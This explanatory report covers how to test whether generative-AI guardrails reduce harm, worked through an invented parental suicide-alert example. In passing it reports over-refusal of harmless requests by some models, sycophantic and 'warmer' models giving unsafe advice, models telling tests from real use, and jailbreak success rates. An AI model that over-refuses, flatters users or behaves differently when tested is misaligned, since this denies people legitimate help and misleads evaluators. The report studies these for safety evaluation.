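# Evidence-based design of guardrails for generative AI: what counts as robust evidence and who should supply it

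## What guardrails are and what it takes to show that one works

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video in response to a request. A guardrail is any measure, in the model, in the product around it or in law, meant to prevent or reduce harm from such a system. Examples include a chatbot's refusal to explain how to build a bomb and a law that requires developers to report accidents. Arguments for a new guardrail usually start with a plausible explanation of how it would help. Whether it does help has to be tested separately, in a way that is more like testing a medicine than testing software.

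### Kinds of guardrail

Trained refusals, such as refusing to give bomb-making instructions, are built into the model. People rate the model's answers during training, and developers adjust the model towards the answers that raters prefer. Developers also write attacks and train the model to resist them.

Input and output filters are separate programs that check a user's message before the model receives it, or the model's answer before the user sees it. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (2025) describes a moderation component in Aila, an AI lesson planner for teachers, that classifies lessons as safe, needing content guidance, or toxic.

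Interface features, such as a reminder to take a break after an hour of chatting, change what surrounds the conversation. Access limits restrict who can use a system. Under its safety framework, for example, the South Korean company Naver may open a system with identified risks only to authorised users. Legal duties bind the company rather than the software. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, sets requirements on incident reporting and on transparency about safety frameworks. The Naver and California examples come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review for governments of the evidence on general-purpose AI and its risks.

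Developers usually stack several of these measures so that one may catch what another misses. This makes it harder to show that any one guardrail works, because its effect depends on the others. For example, a filter placed after a model that already refuses nearly every bad request will have little to catch.

### Four links from a guardrail to less harm

This report illustrates methods with a fictional example, in which a company runs a chatbot that many teenagers use. When a teenager's messages suggest suicidal intent, the product sends an alert to a parent's phone. The example does not describe any company's product, and its figures are also invented.

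To show that this alert works, evidence has to establish four things, each of which depends on the one before:

1. The guardrail operates as described. The detector picks out messages that express suicidal intent, and the alert goes out.
2. It changes what the system does. In ordinary use, parents receive timely warnings about teenagers whose danger the product would otherwise have passed over in silence.
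3. That changes what people do or suffer. Parents respond, teenagers get help, and fewer of them injure themselves.
4. Total harm falls once side effects are counted. The injuries prevented outweigh the damage from false alarms, from teenagers who stop confiding in anyone, and from those who take the same conversation to another chatbot with no alert (displacement).

A guardrail can fail at any step between working as specified and having its intended effect. A filter may work as specified and leave the product's behaviour almost unchanged, because users who meet a block can rephrase the request or split it into smaller steps. A parent may receive an accurate alert and not know what to do with it. Side effects also matter. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points to work on toxicity filters in which a narrow definition of safety often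 led to overblocking, making the system less useful even where no real harm was present.

The later links in the chain matter more for some guardrails than for others. A refusal to give out a dangerous recipe achieves part of its purpose immediately. An alert has no effect until somebody reads it and acts, so proof that it fires correctly is worth little by itself. A legal duty has an even longer chain because it must first change how a company behaves.

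### Harm outcomes, proxies and counterfactuals

The harm outcome is the injury or loss that a guardrail is meant to reduce. For the parental alert, it is self-harm and suicide. Such outcomes are rare, slow to appear and often private, so testers usually measure a proxy, something easier to count that stands in for the harm. The most common proxy is the share of bad requests that a model refuses.

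A worked case shows how far a proxy can drift. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose adjusting refusal rates for how often people actually make each kind of request:

exposure per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content (15.2% against 2.2%). But self-harm requests made up 0.05% of real queries and sexual ones 5.93%. The formula gives 0.022 × 0.0005, or about 1 unrefused self-harm request per 100,000 queries, and 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 900 for sexual content. (The paper's own table has roughly 120 for the latter,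 which does not follow from its inputs.) The sevenfold difference on the test becomes a difference of about eight hundredfold in exposure. Exposure does not measure harm, though, and one answered question about methods of suicide may matter more than all 900 answered requests for sexual content.

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people without the guardrail. Nobody can observe it directly, but without an estimate of it, a count of outcomes can't show whether the guardrail worked. Suppose the parental alert goes out for 1,000 teenagers and 10 of them injure themselves in the following month. If 15 would have done so without the alert, it prevented 5 injuries. If 10 would have, it made no difference, and if 8 would have, it added 2. In all three cases, the company's records show 1,000 alerts and 990 unhurt teenagers. Distinguishing between the cases requires a comparison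 with similar teenagers whose parents received no alert.

Methodologists group the ways such a comparison can mislead under four kinds of validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts this scheme from social science to trials of AI.

- Construct validity asks whether the thing measured is really the thing that matters.
- Internal validity asks whether the guardrail, and not something else that differed between the groups, caused the difference in outcome.
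- External validity asks whether the result would hold for other people, other settings and other versions of the system.
- Statistical validity asks whether the data are plentiful and steady enough to tell a real effect from chance.

A study can have one kind of validity and lack another. A large, carefully randomised trial of the alert that counted only how many parents opened the message would have excellent internal validity but would not show whether the alert affected self-harm.

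### Where published tests stop

Most published safety tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the model's replies. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% reported a pass-or-fail rate as their main or only result. About 68% used single-turn exchanges, although a crisis may emerge only over a long conversation. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less severe harm. These counts come from manual coding, and Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat them as trends. Their main criticism is that benchmark builders treat measures such as refusal rates as proxies for real-world outcomes, even though halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily reduce people's exposure to harm by the same proportion.

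A benchmark is designed to measure model output, so even a well-made one cannot provide evidence beyond the second link. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) sorted existing evaluations into three layers: what the system can produce, what happens when people use it, and what effects it has on institutions and society. It found few evaluations at the second and third layers. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 sources published after release. They considered only the first of these layers, the properties of the model, because effects on people depend on how somebody deploys it. Even within that scope, they found developers' reporting sparse.

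Aila is a conscientious example of this pattern. Before launch, its makers compared the moderation component's judgements with those of the people who had written and assessed an existing set of lessons, and they took part in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). After launch, they tested it on 45,000 user-created lessons and found gaps, such as lessons about events more recent than the model's training data. All of this testing concerns the content of lessons, which may well be enough for a tool whose output a teacher reads before any pupil does, but would not be enough for an alert about suicide.

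Mental health care, the setting closest to the parental alert, has more studies with human participants, though not many.

| Review | Studies | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Leung and colleagues | 66 | 37 used invented cases or simulations, 22 used existing records, 7 collected data in live use |
| *It's Not Only Attention We Need* | 55 | 37 tested technical feasibility, 4 measured effects on treatment |
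| *Barriers and Facilitators* | 27 | 18 had no control group |

The first row comes from *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), the second from the systematic review *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, and the third from *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*. These reviews cover uses of language models in care, including but not limited to guardrails, and none sorts studies by the four links. The claim that most guardrail tests stop at the second link is therefore an inference from several surveys with consistent findings, not a direct count.

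The literature on suicide is smaller still. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, found 11 eligible studies, one of them a pilot randomised trial. In another, researchers put 30 questions to each of three commercial chatbots 100 times, which gave 9,000 responses. All three chatbots declined the questions that experts had rated most dangerous, and two of them always answered the safest ones. On questions between those extremes, the chatbots' willingness to answer did not follow the experts' ratings. The models were 2024 versions that have since been replaced, so the finding may not hold for current ones. It still suggests that a detector for the parental alert would need the closest testing on cases of intermediate risk, since the obvious ones are easier.

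Yu and colleagues tried to bring a benchmark closer to measuring harm among American teenagers. They scored chatbots' replies in mental-health scenarios, then weighted the failures by how many teenagers each product reaches and how common and serious each problem is. For suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times greater for the OpenAI model, chiefly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. This measure improves on a bare failure rate and can help a regulator decide where to look first. However, it is still a calculation about exposure, and Yu and colleagues state that it estimates neither the probability of harm nor the number of teenagers harmed.

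Even the second link is less secure than published scores suggest. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) notes that seemingly minor choices, such as the order of responses or the model that does the grading, can substantially change a safety result. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) notes that a model's output changes with the form of the interaction and with access to web search, so a test through a developer's programming interface may miss how the consumer product behaves. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), safety benchmark scores often track a model's general capability, so ordinary technical progress can be mistaken for progress on safety. That paper proposes measuring what a person and an AI system can accomplish together.

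### What the International AI Safety Report 2026 concludes

Evidence of safeguards' real-world effectiveness "remains limited", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio and colleagues say this is mainly because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring to show how far current practices reduce risk, and because developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. An earlier interim paper, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), gave a third reason, which is that models change so fast that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions before the next version arrives. The 2026 report's judgement carries some extra weight because it makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 independent experts contributed to or advised on it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

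The 2026 report documents mostly second-link evidence, which is mixed. Attacks on safeguards succeeded less often over the course of 2025, but a skilled attacker given ten attempts could still get through about half the time.

The report calls the difference between a system's results in tests before release and its behaviour in use the "evaluation gap". Part of the gap comes from poor tests, and part from people using general-purpose systems in more ways than any test designer can foresee. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use. In one study the report cites, which is especially relevant to a chatbot for teenagers, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those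 of the more reliable originals, so a company that relied on those scores would have seen no reason to hold back the warmer version.

Policymakers therefore face what the report calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks and possible remedies accumulates slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do nothing or make matters worse, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed in the meantime. The company faces the same choice with the parental alert. If it launches the alert untested, some teenagers may learn to hide their distress from both the chatbot and their parents. If it waits two years for a trial, teenagers go without whatever protection the alert offers during that time. Experts disagree about how much evidence is enough to justify acting. How serious an early mistake is depends a good deal on the kind of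 guardrail, since a company can withdraw a filter or an alert within days if the results are bad, whereas a major law typically takes years to pass.

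## Stating the claim to be tested

The *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Husted and Kim, would require companies that run companion chatbots to notify a parent "without unreasonable delay" when a minor expresses suicidal ideation. The bill's definition covers any dialogue in which a minor expresses thoughts of self-harm or suicide, so it does not distinguish a passing thought from an immediate plan. The bill orders a study of how companion chatbots affect self-harm, but does not require measuring whether the notification reduces it. Nearly a dozen states have passed laws on detecting suicidal messages. Several of these laws require "evidence-based methods" without defining them, as Hanson notes in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*.

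Some companies already send such alerts. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced one for ChatGPT, and Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced another for Meta AI. In both systems, software flags a conversation and a person reviews it before the alert goes out. Neither announcement specifies a result that would count as failure. Parents seem to want alerts. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), parents asked for alerts about concerning prompts more than any other kind of transparency.

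The slogan behind all of this is roughly "parents should know when their child is in danger". Few people would disagree with it, but no data could contradict it. To make it testable, somebody has to specify six things.

| Part of the claim | What the slogan leaves open | One way to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Distress, suicidal thoughts, injury or death? | Self-injury, including suicide attempts, that needs medical care |
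| People at risk | All teenagers, or only those the detector flags? | Everyone aged 13 to 17 with an account linked to a parent's on the launch date |
| Mechanism | How does a message to a parent reduce danger? | A parent learns of the danger, talks with the teenager, locks up medicines and weapons, and finds treatment |
| Comparison | Better than what? | The same chatbot showing a crisis helpline but alerting nobody |
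| Outcome measure and time span | Counted how, and for how long? | Share of teenagers with such an injury within six months, from medical records and confidential surveys |
| Smallest effect worth having | How much better? | 3 fewer injured teenagers per 10,000 |

The choice of harm to measure matters because an alert could prompt a parent to lock the medicine cabinet, which could reduce injuries without changing anyone's suicidal thoughts. A study that measured only those thoughts would miss that benefit.

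The claim has to cover all the teenagers an alert could affect, including those who never set one off because they have learned to keep quiet. A company would naturally study only the teenagers whose messages set off an alert, since it has their records, but the study would then miss those the guardrail had silenced. Researchers therefore have to fix the group before launch and keep following anyone who leaves it. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, although the parent is told.

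*Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* (Burke, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest real data on the mechanism. It reports a survey of 217 American parents who had received an alert from MMGuardian, an app that monitors a child's phone. About 32% said the alert was how they first learned that their child might be at risk. About 70% opened it within five minutes, about three-quarters asked the child directly about suicidal thoughts, and about a third locked up dangerous items. Each step of the mechanism therefore happens in some families. The survey can't show how many injuries the alerts prevented, because it had no comparison group and left out parents who felt no concern on reading the alert.

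Six months is a compromise. A one-week study would record parents' first reactions but miss a teenager who stops confiding months after an alert. Over two years, the chatbot would change so much that the study would no longer be testing the same product.

Choosing the smallest effect worth having means weighing the injuries prevented against the families frightened. Suppose that 30 of every 10,000 linked teenagers would injure themselves within six months with only the helpline message, and that the company sends 300 alerts per 10,000. If injuries fall to 27, 100 families receive a frightening message for each injury prevented. If they fall to 29, 300 families do. Parents, teenagers and clinicians should decide which of these trades is acceptable before anyone knows the result, because statistical analysis can't settle that question. The smallest effect they would accept also determines how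 large a study has to be.

The full claim is that, among 13- to 17-year-olds with linked accounts, adding a parental alert to a chatbot that already shows a crisis helpline reduces the number who need medical care for self-injury within six months by at least 3 per 10,000, because parents learn of the danger and act on it. The claim is written out in full so that a test could show it to be false.

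### Harms the alert might cause

Programmes sometimes worsen what they set out to improve. *Development of a framework of potential adverse effects of interventions* calls this a "paradoxical" effect and gives the example of a British school-improvement programme whose trial found such effects on academic outcomes, including reading progress. Public health researchers can anticipate these effects with a "dark" logic model, which traces how a programme might do harm rather than how it should do good, as an ordinary logic model does. *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, the protocol for a trial of an alcohol health programme, includes a dark logic model.

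A dark logic model for the alert would start with teenagers who stop confiding in the AI. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) analysed Reddit posts and surveyed 202 people with recent mental health problems. It found that people turned to AI mostly because they feared that telling a person would burden loved ones, expose them to judgement, or set off consequences they could not control, and less because care was out of reach. A parental alert gives teenagers the same reasons to avoid confiding in an AI.

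Teenagers describe similar fears. *Characterizing Silence* (Spears, Shin and Cha, 2025) surveyed 154 American adolescents with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. About 28% had told none of their family or peers, but the sample left out those who had told everyone, so this is not a rate for suicidal teenagers in general. The main reasons respondents gave for keeping silent were self-reliance and fear of a negative reaction. In *Understanding adolescents’ perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care*, participants said they would answer less honestly with a parent in the room. Experts interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) were divided. One warned that automatic alerts could damage trust. They saw explicit suicidal ideation as a reason to notify someone, but not most ordinary sadness.

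This harm can look like success. If the number of alerts falls by half over a year, either fewer teenagers are in danger or more of them are hiding it. The company needs a separate measure, such as a confidential survey asking teenagers whether they have told anyone, human or chatbot, about suicidal thoughts.

Punishment at home is the next route. In the survey by Burke and colleagues, punishing or grounding the child was among the least common responses. But nearly a third of parents restricted the child's phone and just under 10% cut time with friends, which a teenager may also experience as punishment. About a quarter said the alert had damaged their child's trust in them, even though 62% thought it had improved the relationship overall. The parents were describing their own conduct and were willing to answer a survey about it, so the true rate of punishment could well be higher. A study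 of the alert would have to ask the teenagers privately whether anyone had punished, threatened or hit them because of it.

The list should also include false alarms and users moving to other chatbots. Meta accepts that it will sometimes alert parents without real cause. To detect users moving elsewhere, researchers must count injuries among people rather than active accounts.

### Marginal risk

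The comparison is the most likely of the six parts to change the verdict. In debates about misuse, it is framed as marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out how to assess marginal risk for models that anyone can download. An analyst first identifies the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without such models. The analyst then asks what risk the models add, how easily society could defend against that added risk, and which assumptions the answer depends on.

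The added risk differs by threat. A model that repeats facts about pathogens from Wikipedia adds little. Image models that people can adapt to depict a particular person add a good deal, because they let non-experts make fake sexual images that once took skill with Photoshop. The paper checked seven earlier studies of misuse against its framework and found six incomplete. None of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

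Marginal risk also limits how much good a guardrail can do. Suppose 50 people ask a chatbot for dangerous instructions and 40 of them would otherwise find them through a search engine. A perfect refusal rule stops at most 10 people, so a company that reports 50 blocked requests overstates the benefit at least fivefold. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not make this kind of comparison systematically. The framework also warns that a comparison made on release day cannot settle how much harm will follow, because users can later remove a model's protections through further training. Comparing each new model only with the previous one can also hide growth in the total risk, because each increase may look small.

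### How the comparison can reverse a verdict

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the researcher Ben Tappin applies the same reasoning to everyday use. He argues that whether a chatbot harms somebody depends on what that person would otherwise have done, and that a different assumption about that can change the direction of the effect as well as its size. He says the point isn't new but that people keep overlooking it.

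His main example is an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree. Participants discussed a real quarrel with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot, and those who got the sycophantic one ended up more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. In one version, however, the researchers had instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Most people with a grievance would otherwise talk to a spouse or a friend, who might take their side even more readily than the chatbot. The experiment shows that more sycophancy does more harm than less, but not whether people would be better off without the chatbot.

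A loneliness study that Tappin discusses did vary the alternative to using a chatbot. Participants spent 15 minutes talking with GPT-3, talking with a stranger online, watching YouTube, or alone with their thoughts. The chatbot reduced loneliness compared with YouTube or solitude, and did about as well as the stranger. The study did not compare it with spending time with friends.

The parental alert can go from helpful to harmful in the same way. The invented figures below show how many teenagers per 10,000 are injured over six months.

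| What the chatbot would do without the alert | Injured without the alert | Injured with the alert | Effect of choosing the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | 27 | 8 fewer |
| Show a crisis helpline | 30 | 27 | 3 fewer |
| Show a helpline and help the teenager choose an adult to tell | 24 | 27 | 3 more |

OpenAI defended its alert by arguing that acting is better than staying silent. That is the comparison in the top row, and it is the easiest test for the alert to pass. Meta AI directed teenagers to helplines before Meta added its alert, so the middle row is the relevant comparison for Meta. A legislature can require any of these designs, so before mandating the alert it should compare it with the best alternative. On these figures, it should reject the alert.

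Laws can leave the comparison undefined. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative systems that lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines that specifies whether "otherwise" means no AI, a different version of the same AI, or some other source of advice. He wants better evidence on what chatbots replace but concedes that it is hard to collect, because people misremember what they used to do, and the friends they would once have called may be less available now that they use chatbots too.

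### Five steps for misuse safeguards, and which ones carry over

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has published a procedure for evaluating safeguards against misuse. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

1. State the requirements. A usage policy that forbids malicious cyber attacks becomes a requirement that safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The developer also names the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions.
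2. Set out the safeguards plan. This lists the measures that stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, those that keep attackers from gaining access, and those that keep the other measures working over time.
3. Document evidence of sufficiency. Sources include red-teaming, tests on fixed datasets and automated attacks, with outsiders either gathering the evidence or assessing it.
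4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks (prompts that get past safeguards) keep appearing.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the reassessment plan suffice. The developer writes a justification, shares it with outside reviewers and may publish a redacted version.

Much of the procedure also applies to the parental alert, although it was written with attackers in mind rather than suicidal teenagers. The alert needs a written plan covering the detector, the human reviewers and the advice to parents. It needs reassessment when slang changes, the company updates the model, or teenagers work out which phrases trigger it. It also needs a written decision that outsiders can criticise.

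The company has to rewrite the statement of requirements before using it here. It has to replace the attackers with the people at risk, and add a comparison and a smallest worthwhile effect, neither of which appears in AISI's cyber example. Without these additions, an alert that left every teenager worse off could still meet the requirement.

The evidence step changes most. A red team can test whether a determined person gets past a filter, but researchers have to study families to learn how a father reacts to a text message at eleven at night.

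Evaluators also have no agreed way to judge whether misuse safeguards are effective, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Two of the paper's recommendations suit the alert well: publishing the rate of false positives on harmless prompts, and reporting results for each version of the product that people use. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* has since shown how evaluations can be used in a safety case, a structured argument that risk stays below a stated level.

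### Registering the outcome and the analysis

AISI's procedure ends with a decision about whether the evidence is good enough, and a company that has already seen the results has an obvious reason to decide that it is. Preregistration guards against this. Before they have any data, the researchers publish a dated document that fixes the main outcome, the time span, who counts as a participant and how they will analyse the results.

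The arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose the alert has no effect at all, and the researchers examine five outcomes, separately for boys and girls, at one month and at six months. That makes 20 comparisons. With the usual threshold, each has a 5% chance of looking like a real effect by luck. If the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

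So an alert that has no effect would still appear to work on at least one outcome nearly two times in three. The real figure would be somewhat lower because the outcomes overlap, but a company that could pick its best result afterwards would still often have a false success to report. Naming one main outcome in advance brings that risk back to 5%.

Decisions about whom to exclude can do as much damage. Tappin points out that the loneliness study in places dropped participants because of answers they gave after the experiment had begun, which can bias the result. In a study of the alert, a registered plan would keep teenagers who unlinked their accounts, since they may have done so because of the alert. Researchers might otherwise be tempted to exclude them because they no longer had the guardrail.

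The study's registration needs to include possible harms as well as benefits, or the published report may omit a drop in how much people confide. It also helps to write down what the company will do after each result. The company might commit to keeping the alert if injuries fall by at least 3 per 10,000 with no serious rise in punishment, withdrawing it if injuries rise, and extending the study if the data can't distinguish between the two.

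Researchers who register a study can still report a pattern they did not expect, provided they label it as unplanned and test it again on new data. Registration does not fix a badly chosen outcome, such as a count of parents who opened the alert. In chatbot studies, the company may also replace the model during the study, so researchers should specify in the plan which changes would make the chatbot a different product and what they will do if one occurs.

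## Testing the guardrail on its own

A bench test runs a guardrail on prepared cases, without real users. For the parental alert, it can show whether the detector picks out the right messages, and the company can run it in days without frightening any family. A detector that does badly in this test is not worth a trial with real users.

### Building and running the test

The tester starts by assembling dangerous cases and harmless ones. The harmless cases need as much care as the dangerous ones, because easy ones make the detector look more accurate than it is. A good set includes near misses, such as a teenager who quotes a bleak song lyric or complains that homework is killing her.

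Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis filter from the health company Verily, where most of them work. They used 1,800 messages written by language models. Half expressed a crisis such as suicide, abuse or psychosis, and 91% of those did so explicitly. The other half was harmless and was about topics such as appointments, insurance and lab results. A real chatbot would receive many more messages that fall in between.

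Experts then label each case without seeing the guardrail's output. The two clinicians who labelled Verily's messages agreed almost perfectly, probably because the messages were so clear. Two clinicians also checked 794 messages from a dataset published by the chipmaker NVIDIA, and changed about 7% of the existing labels.

Experts agree much less when they judge an AI's replies. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 replies to mental health prompts. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the usual minimum for acceptable agreement. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each defended a coherent clinical philosophy, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged, so averaging their ratings would produce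 a compromise that none of them holds. For the alert, the tester could ask the experts a narrower question, such as whether a parent should hear about this message today, and report the disputed cases separately.

The tester next runs the guardrail under the same conditions as in the product, because different conditions can change its verdicts. Oak National Academy, the public body in England that built the lesson planner Aila, has a moderation component that checks each section of a lesson as Aila writes it. When Oak ran it on finished lessons, the verdicts often differed from the original ones. In live use, the component might block a lesson at the title "weapons of mass destruction", but the finished text could turn out to be a religious studies lesson on the ethics of such weapons, which is suitable for 15-year-olds. Oak then changed its tests to feed lessons through in pieces.

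Oak also had Aila write over 1,000 test lessons without input from teachers. These were tamer than real ones, because a teacher's requests can pull a lesson away from the curriculum, so Oak tested on real lessons as well. It deliberately made the moderation component oversensitive, and accepts that this will block some harmless lessons. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* gives no error rates, however, so another school system could not tell how many harmless lessons the component blocks.

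The last step is grading, which yields two numbers:

detection rate = dangerous cases flagged ÷ all dangerous cases

false-alarm rate = harmless cases flagged ÷ all harmless cases

Many papers call the detection rate "sensitivity" or "recall", and report "specificity", which is 1 minus the false-alarm rate.

### How many alerts would be right

A parent would want to know what share of alerts are right. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate aren't enough to work this out, because it also depends on how common the danger is. Suppose 1,000,000 teenagers have linked accounts and 1,000 of them are in crisis in a given week. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 900 of the teenagers in crisis and 9,990 of the 999,000 who are not.

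| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |

Perfect detection barely improves the share, while cutting false alarms by 90% raises it to almost half. The unit of the false-alarm rate also matters, because weekly errors add up. If errors are independent from week to week, a rate of 1% a week would give about 23% of families with no crisis at least one false alarm within six months, compared with fewer than 3% at 0.1% a week.

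Nelson and colleagues made the same calculation for Verily's filter, assuming that 0.5% of messages express a crisis. On Verily's own messages, 38% of alerts would be right, compared with 3% on NVIDIA's. The detection rate hardly differed (99% and 98%), but the false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 14.1%. Nelson and colleagues conclude that a person has to check the filter's alerts.

Reviewers can check only a limited number of conversations. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Several of them work at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. An automated grader assessed each conversation four times, and at first clinicians reviewed every conversation that it flagged at least once and Ash's own safety classifier missed. This was more work than the clinicians could sustain, so the team raised the threshold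 to three flags out of four.

At that stricter setting, the grader flagged 11 of 600 randomly chosen conversations. Clinicians who had not seen its verdicts judged that 6 of the 11 (55%) involved suicide or self-harm. That share is higher than the invented detector's 8% largely because about 1% of the Ash conversations involved such risk, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the alert example. If the risk had been that rare in the Ash conversations, the same error rates would have made about 11% of flags correct.

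### Counting refusals and referrals

A guardrail often has more than two possible outcomes, and the tester has to decide how to count the others. For example, a case flagged for human review, as happens at OpenAI and Meta, has been neither blocked nor passed. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports a test of a defence for AI systems that use outside tools. The defence sent 68.5% of all traffic to a human reviewer. Depending on how the tester counts those referrals, the same run has either a detection rate of 94.77% and a false-alarm rate of 11.70%, or a detection rate of 0.80% and a false-alarm rate of 1.51%. Testers should therefore report how many cases the guardrail passed, referred and blocked.

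Refusals cause a similar problem. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen biological sequences for toxins, and some models refused to examine many of the sequences.

| Model | Toxins it declined to examine | Harmless sequences it declined to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |

The detection rate changes about tenfold depending on whether refusals are left out of the count or treated as flags. The two larger models refused toxins more often than harmless sequences, so a refusal carries some information, but it doesn't show that the model recognised a toxin.

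The right-hand column measures over-refusal, or the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a system refuses. Testers should report it beside every detection rate, because a system that refuses everything has perfect detection. For example, Stamatis and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to several models. Ash never directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated high-risk, but it also directly answered the safest questions only 5% of the time, while GPT-5 always did. Stamatis and colleagues concede that this might be good judgement or indiscriminate avoidance.

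### Checking the graders

Tens of thousands of replies are too many for people to grade, so most testers use a language model. They then need to check a sample of its grades against those of human experts.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tested an automated grader of chatbots' handling of suicide risk by comparing its ratings with clinicians' ratings. Across 1,350 pairs of ratings, the grader rated the reply as less dangerous than the clinician did in 4.5% of pairs and as more dangerous in 3.9%. Because these percentages include pairs where the clinician saw no serious danger, the grader must have underrated more than 4.5% of the seriously dangerous replies.

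Raw agreement can also mislead. If a grader and an expert each called 90% of replies harmful at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots as counsellors, the automated grader agreed with two experts on 78% to 87% of verdicts, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. The grader flagged more than 90% of the replies that the experts called harmful, so much of the disagreement was over replies that only the grader called harmful.

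Graders are least reliable when the right answer isn't obvious. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found that graders were more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Different graders also often disagreed about the same output. A teenager's hints are probably closer to the regulated-advice cases than to overt harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked graders against 6,442 human-verified samples from tests in which someone was attacking the model. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance, partly because attacks produce odd, garbled replies unlike those used to validate the graders. They also overestimated how often attacks succeeded, which can make a guardrail look worse than it is.

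In *SAGE*, Eslamimehr (2026) sent 84 cases to each of ten models and received 794 replies, but the automated graders returned usable judgements on only 375. If the graders failed more often on dangerous replies, the published rates would be too favourable, and the study had no human graders to check whether this happened.

### What a clean record proves

If the detector catches all 300 crisis messages in a test, its true miss rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of 300 independent tests without a miss is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1% this is about 5%, so a detector that misses one message in a hundred would still pass the test about one time in twenty. More generally, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the true failure rate at about 3 ÷ n after n independent tests with no failures.

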